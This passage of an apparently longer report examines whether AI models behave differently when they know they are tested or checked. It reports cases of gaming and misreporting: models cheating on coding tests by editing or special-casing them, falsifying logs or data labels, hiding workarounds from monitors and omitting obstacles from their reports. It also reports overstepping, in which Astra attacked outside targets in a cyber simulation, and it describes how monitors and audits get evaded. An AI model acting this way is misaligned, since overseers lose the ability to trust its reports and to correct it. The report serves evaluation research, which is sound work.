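| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Other recent models show the same trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reads Google's safety report as showing much higher awareness of being tested, with unclear effects on behaviour. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

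The replayed coding tasks come closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's records and had each model redo the last step with simulated tools. The several models that produced the original sessions mentioned being tested in only 0.76% of them. Astra may be more suspicious than those models, or the replays may look artificial. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, so the replays were fairly convincing.

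A model can also recognise a test without saying so in writing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods, argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness because searches of written reasoning miss such cases. If the staff tested an advisor on practice memos and found no remarks about tests, they could not conclude that it had treated the memos as real.

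### Changes in behaviour

Models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested. OpenAI found that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering models' internal representations of being tested changed their behaviour on safety tests.

The effect seems to depend on what the model stands to gain. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 answered questions after learning that a score above a threshold would block its release. Its reasoning about being tested increased over the training stage. It did not increase in a version where a score below the threshold would block release, which gave o3 no reason to do badly. The American polluters also responded only where they had something to gain.

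Awareness of oversight does not always change behaviour. In another test, o3 filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over the training stage it reasoned increasingly about oversight, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In a third test, which pressed o3 to falsify a log, later training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples and reasoning about grading or monitoring from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave such reasoning out.

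One of Apollo's tests of Astra measured false statements directly. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 0.015%, but only for that task and prompt. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often and the testing lasted only three days.

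Two tests with similar aims gave different results for Astra. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not know how much this influenced its behaviour.

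When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. A leader might likewise get fewer unsupported figures by forbidding them outright than by assuming the advisor knows not to include them.

### Cheating on visible tests

Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. An AI system that can read those tests is like an advisor that knows which claims the staff will check. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) edited tests to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer was 2. They told models to follow the written task and to stop and report any flawed test. A model could pass the edited tests only by disobeying these instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

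On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

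| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a human, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Letting an advisor mark a claim as "not verified" would be similar to giving it the option of calling a human. It may not help every advisor, since the option of calling a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. When models got feedback after failing and could try again, their average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. This is another reason to draw a fresh sample whenever the staff return a memo for correction.

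Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. A model that cannot see an altered test has little chance of passing it, so this result does not show that the models became more honest. A random draw after the memo is finished also removes the opportunity to cheat. Hiding the tests made models worse at the original, unaltered tasks as well. The staff should not see a similar decline, since an advisor can get a berth count right without knowing whether anyone will check it.

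Models try to work out how they are being checked, even when they cannot see the checks. In reasoning that OpenAI published, models guess about "hidden tests" and a "hidden evaluation". As training went on, o3 also searched more often for a grading program that it assumed existed. OpenAI did not measure how often such guesses were right. The staff should keep the list of sampled claims and any notes on past checks out of files that the advisor can open.

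### Deciding what counts as cheating

A model can also reach a right answer in a way the test's designers did not intend, and the test may then no longer measure the intended skill. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent matters to the measurement whether or not the model knew it was violating that intent.

The score depends on how evaluators treat such answers. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions among Claude Opus 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When it blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%. For a different configuration of the model, Anthropic simply marked three such answers as wrong.

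An advisor could similarly copy a figure from the staff's record of verified claims. The figure is true, so it does not count as an error in the memo. But it is not evidence of how well the advisor finds facts for itself, so the staff should leave it out when estimating the advisor's accuracy on future memos.

### Errors that evaluators miss

An advisor can also learn to make errors that its checkers overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models that answered questions and wrote programs. Their training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people are likely to approve. The paper concludes that this imperfect reward taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

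A second experiment in the paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained a model with a reward for correct answers, which for programs meant passing every test. The model became more accurate, but human evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Staff who judge a claim by how well the advisor defends it could therefore prefer the less accurate of two advisors, so they should check the claim against its source instead.

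The models in that experiment are long out of date, but evaluators still miss errors. Zhong and colleagues had AI systems look for cheating in the work of 2025 models. They caught 86–89% of it in the puzzles and only 42–65% in the software projects. After 30 clean checks of a memo, the upper bound on its rate of false claims would be about 11% if the checkers caught 89% of false claims, and about 23% if they caught 42%. The catch rates for code may not apply to facts about ports, but they suggest that the staff should measure the checkers' catch rate on claims as complex as those in the memo.

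In OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as tidying the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was getting around a restriction. An AI monitor that read only the models' reasoning had more trouble identifying Astra's cheating. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the OpenAI summary that thezvi quotes.

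### Strategy and by-products of training

A model can mislead its checkers without trying to, because training on their verdicts removes only the errors they notice. This is enough to explain the 2024 results. A model behaves strategically if it uses what it knows about the checks to decide what to write, as o3 seems to have done when a high score would block its release.

Even that habit may have come from training with a different purpose. No one trained o3 to look for alignment tests, and OpenAI suggests that reasoning about how graders work may help a model earn many kinds of rewards.

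The upper bound from a random sample holds in either case, but the remedies differ. If training left a weakness on contracts, the staff can find it by sampling contracts. But a strategic advisor might improve its claims about contracts as soon as it learned of the new checks and become careless about something else, so the staff would have to keep sampling every subject.

### Simulated firms that time their violations

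A simulation in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) is relevant to how well a hidden schedule works against someone trying to evade it. Simulated firms report a figure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. The firms follow fixed scripts and are not AI models. Under one script, a firm reports the true figure in rounds when it knows the regulator will audit it and adds five percentage points in all others.

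When the regulator picked four rounds at random but announced them, it never caught this firm in 30 simulations. When it kept the draw secret, the firm had to guess which rounds to report honestly in, and the regulator caught it every time. This is unsurprising, because a firm that guesses four rounds escapes only if all four audits fall on them, which has a probability of 1 in 495. Auditing every later round after a suspicious report did not help if the firm knew the initial schedule, because the firm reported honestly in the scheduled rounds and so never triggered the extra audits.

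A firm following another script avoided detection without knowing the schedule. When the true figure was low, it based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The regulator allowed for more random error in small samples, so its tolerance grew from about three percentage points to nearly ten, and it did not detect the firm's five-point exaggeration. When the regulator required at least 500 cases, it caught the firm at the first audit, but this rule would also penalise a firm that really had few cases.

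An advisor could also make a claim less likely to fail a check by giving a wide range, such as writing that a port can unload "7,000 to 11,000 tonnes a day". If the true figure is 7,100, the claim passes the check, but the province may need 8,500. The staff could limit the width of the range for any number the plan depends on, with exceptions where no one knows the figure more precisely.

Burnat and Davidson's simulated firms have no payoffs and do not learn, so the results cannot show whether a real firm or an AI advisor would behave the same way.

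### An experiment with a memo advisor

None of these experiments tested an advisor whose factual claims were randomly checked. The coding studies come close, but they involve testing programs instead of checking claims against sources. Agarwal and colleagues tested every program in their experiment with a solver and an auditor.

A direct experiment could use an invented province, so that no model could know the facts from its training. Researchers would write a set of documents that settles every factual question about the port, the road and the fuel contracts, then ask a model for many memos of 200 claims each. Before writing each memo, the model would receive one of four messages, chosen at random:

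| Message about checks | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| None | The model's usual error rate |
| Staff will check 30 random claims | The effect of random checks |
| Staff will check 30 claims about one named subject | Whether errors move to other subjects |
| Staff will check every claim | The effect of certain detection |

The researchers would choose the named subject at random for each memo, so that one subject being harder could not explain a difference between them. For half of the memos, the instructions would also give the model a reason to favour the port, such as a client who owns it. The researchers would then check all 200 claims against the documents, including those the staff in the scenario would have left unchecked. They would also count vague claims and important omissions, since a model might respond to checks by making fewer claims that can be verified.

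The number of memos needed depends on how strongly errors cluster within a memo. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 7%, the researchers would need about 2,200 claims per message, or 11 memos, if errors were independent. If errors in the same memo had a correlation of 0.05, they would need about 120 memos per message.

A second stage would test whether differences in the memos could be a by-product of training. The researchers would train one copy of the model on corrections from random checks and another on corrections about the port only. Both would then write memos without any message about checks. If the first copy improved on both the port and contracts, but the second improved only on the port, the pattern of past checks would explain the difference. If the model's memos instead changed in the first stage, as soon as it read a message and before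 any new training, that would show it was using information about the checks.

The model might also recognise the whole exercise as a test. The researchers could make the documents resemble real government files, look for remarks about tests in the model's reasoning, and separately analyse the memos for which it made no such remarks. OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks and still found about 57% fewer serious problems with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The method cannot rule out that a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

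If announcing random checks reduced errors across the whole memo, a leader would have some evidence that the checks deter the advisor from making errors as well as measure how often it makes them. If announcing checks on the port improved only the claims about the port, the leader would have a strong reason to keep the selection secret. If none of the messages made any difference, the staff could still use a random sample to estimate the error rate, but they should not expect announcing one to improve the memo.
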